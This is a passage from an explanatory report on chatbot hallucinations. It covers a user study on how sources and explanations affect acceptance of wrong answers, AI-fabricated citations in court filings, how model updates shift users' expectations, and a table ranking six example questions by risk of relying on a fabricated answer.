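Without sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible. Explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources alone increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones, but people with sources still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers.

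The best format depends on how accurate the model is. In this experiment, people did slightly better overall with sources alone than with both. If the same percentages held for a model that was right 90% of the time, they would get 74% of the questions right with both and 69% with sources alone. People would do equally well with either format if the model were right about 57% of the time.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong and people had sources, those who opened at least one answered 37% of the questions correctly, compared with 24% for those who opened none. People chose whether to open sources, so some of that difference may come from other differences between the two groups. In a smaller study, 16 people who thought aloud while using ChatGPT clicked on sources much more often, perhaps because a researcher was watching.

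Theta's sources were all real, relevant and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues point out that fake or irrelevant sources might instead make a wrong answer look more trustworthy. That risk also applies to the most common error in HALLUHARD when models used search, which was attaching a correct reference to a claim it doesn't support. A user who sees the link but doesn't open it is reassured without having checked whether the source supports the claim.

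People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself (70%, compared with 83% when it was consistent). One of Theta's wrong answers, for example, stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only three explanations contained a contradiction, so the questions themselves may account for part of the difference. None of the right answers had one, so the study didn't test whether people would also reject a right answer with a careless slip in its explanation.

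Users can check for an invented date by asking the question again, because the model may give a different date, an inconsistency that a single answer can't show. Kalai and colleagues automated this check and removed many of the models' wrong answers.

### Court filings as a test

Inventing court cases is probably the best-known weakness of chatbots. In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a judge in Manhattan fined two lawyers over a brief full of cases ChatGPT had made up. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, recalled expecting the publicity to stop many other professionals from making the same mistake.

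Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in France, keeps a public list of later cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, put the total at 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026.

Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reported that Charlotin was adding two or three cases a day to the list in September 2025 and five or six a day by December. The quarterly count has since fallen, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by late November, but the quarter was only a little over half finished, and more cases from it may still be added.

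Most of the people in these cases are not lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American cases as of 12 October. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 confirmed and suspected incidents and provisionally classes 64% as involving people without a lawyer and 18% as involving lawyers.

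These numbers alone aren't enough to tell whether people learned from the publicity. Suppose 1,000 lawyers use AI for research and one in 50 cites an invented case in a court filing, for a total of 20 lawyers. Two years later, 20,000 lawyers use it and one in 200 makes the same mistake. The total has risen to 100, even though the average user is only a quarter as likely to make the mistake.

AI use has grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Many people who represent themselves have probably never filed a case before, so they have had no earlier mistake to learn from. Judges and opposing lawyers may also be checking citations more carefully and catching cases they once missed. The list also leaves out anyone who learned to check citations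 before filing.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were hallucinated. Dividing such a count by the total number of references from that year gives a rate, but the rate can rise because more authors use AI, even if each of them checks more carefully.

The recent fall in court cases is equally ambiguous. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, according to Robert. Errors may also be shifting to types that are harder to spot. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found that fabricated citations were the most common error up to December 2025, but misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent. Only a careful reader can check whether a case supports the argument, even when free software has confirmed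 that the case exists.

Following the same people over time would be a better test of learning, but so far such evidence is anecdotal. Charlotin records a Mississippi case from December 2025 in which the court identified five other cases where the same firm or attorney had admitted misusing AI, despite attending training. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who filed nonexistent quotations although he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. When told of the error, he removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases.

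Both lawyers presumably knew that AI can invent legal material. Their cases suggest that people who know about a weakness don't always check for it in ordinary work. But lists of errors leave out the cases where training worked, so they can't be used to measure how often it succeeded.

### When an update changes the weak areas

Even accurate expectations can become wrong when a developer updates the model. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who, after a year with an AI system, has learned that she can trust its advice on elderly patients. Invented figures show what can happen next:

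| Right decisions per 100 patients | Elderly | Younger |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 80 | 80 |
| AI before the update | 95 | 60 |
| AI after the update | 88 | 92 |

The doctor follows the AI for elderly patients and her own judgement for younger ones. Before the update, she makes 175 correct decisions for 200 patients. The update raises the AI's average accuracy from 77.5% to 90%, but if she keeps dividing patients this way, she makes only 168 correct decisions. If she learned to follow the AI for both groups, she would make 180.

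The 2019 paper calls an update compatible if it fits the expectations that users formed with the old version. Its experiments with users showed that an update can make the AI more accurate but the human-AI team less accurate. The paper proposes adding a term that rewards compatibility to the training objective, so developers can choose how much accuracy to give up for it. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) adapted this objective to individual users, which improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by about 20% on average and by up to 300% for some users.

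Chatbot users face the same problem when a model is updated. In Jung and Gonen's tests, Gemini 3.6 Flash fabricated answers about invented things more often than Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model it replaced. Someone who had learned to rely on the older model to flag an unfamiliar name would have relied on the newer one too much. An update can also leave users too cautious if the model improves, as Claude Fable 5.2 did by a large margin on spatial questions. These comparisons didn't test users, so they don't show how many people the changes misled.

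Cabrera and colleagues suggest that developers publish new descriptions of the model's weak areas with each update. Users can also keep a few questions whose answers they know, including one about something invented, and ask them again when the version changes. A handful of questions will reveal only large changes.

### Sorting six questions by risk

Users can apply much of this evidence before they ask a question. The table ranks six questions someone might ask a chatbot with web search turned off, from most to least risky. Risk here means the chance that the user ends up relying on a fabricated answer.

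| Question | Is the answer rarely recorded? | Does the thing exist? | Is an exact detail needed? | Does the model have a source? | Is the answer easy to check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. When did our village hall open? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No, it may need a visit to an archive |
| 2. Which three court cases made a landlord repair a shared fence? | Probably | Perhaps not | Yes | No | Partly, since finding a case is quicker than reading it |
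| 3. Which papers, with page numbers, show that hedges help bats? | Probably | Probably | Yes | No | Partly, for the same reason |
| 4. How do I set up this npm package that a colleague mentioned? | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | No | Yes, for the package's existence |
| 5. How much notice does the attached lease require? | Yes | Perhaps not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6. In what year did the Berlin Wall fall? | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

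The first four checks concern how likely the model is to fabricate, and the last concerns how likely the user is to catch it. Each combines evidence with judgement:

| Check | What rests on evidence | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity | Models fail more often on facts that fewer pages record. | How many pages record this particular fact |
| Existence | Many models describe invented terms and packages as if they were real. | Whether a colleague's mention is good enough evidence |
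| Exactness | Models often get a reference's title right and its authors wrong. | Whether dates, names and page numbers are equally risky |
| Sources | Search and supplied documents reduce fabrication on many kinds of question. | Whether this document contains the answer |
| Ease of checking | People who opened Theta's sources caught more of its errors. | How far a quick check should move a question down the list |

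The order of these questions is a judgement. The package question might come first if only the chance of fabrication mattered, because the models in Dasu and colleagues' study rarely noticed that an npm package didn't exist. It comes fourth because the user can look up the name in the registry within a minute. Before installing anything, the user should check the registry and confirm that the package is the one the colleague meant, since an attacker may have registered a similar name.

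The village hall question comes first because a wrong date would be hard to detect. A cautious model might decline to answer it, so someone who knows their model often abstains could rank it as less risky. The lease question is low on the list because the user can check the answer against the relevant clause. If the lease doesn't mention a notice period, the model may give some other period from it, so it helps to ask for the clause number and tell the model that the answer may be missing.

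Turning on search would change the order. The village hall question would move down if a local website gives the date, and the package question would become safer if the model checks the registry. The court case question would probably move to the top. The model would be more likely to name real cases, but the user would still have to read them to find out whether any landlord had to repair a fence.
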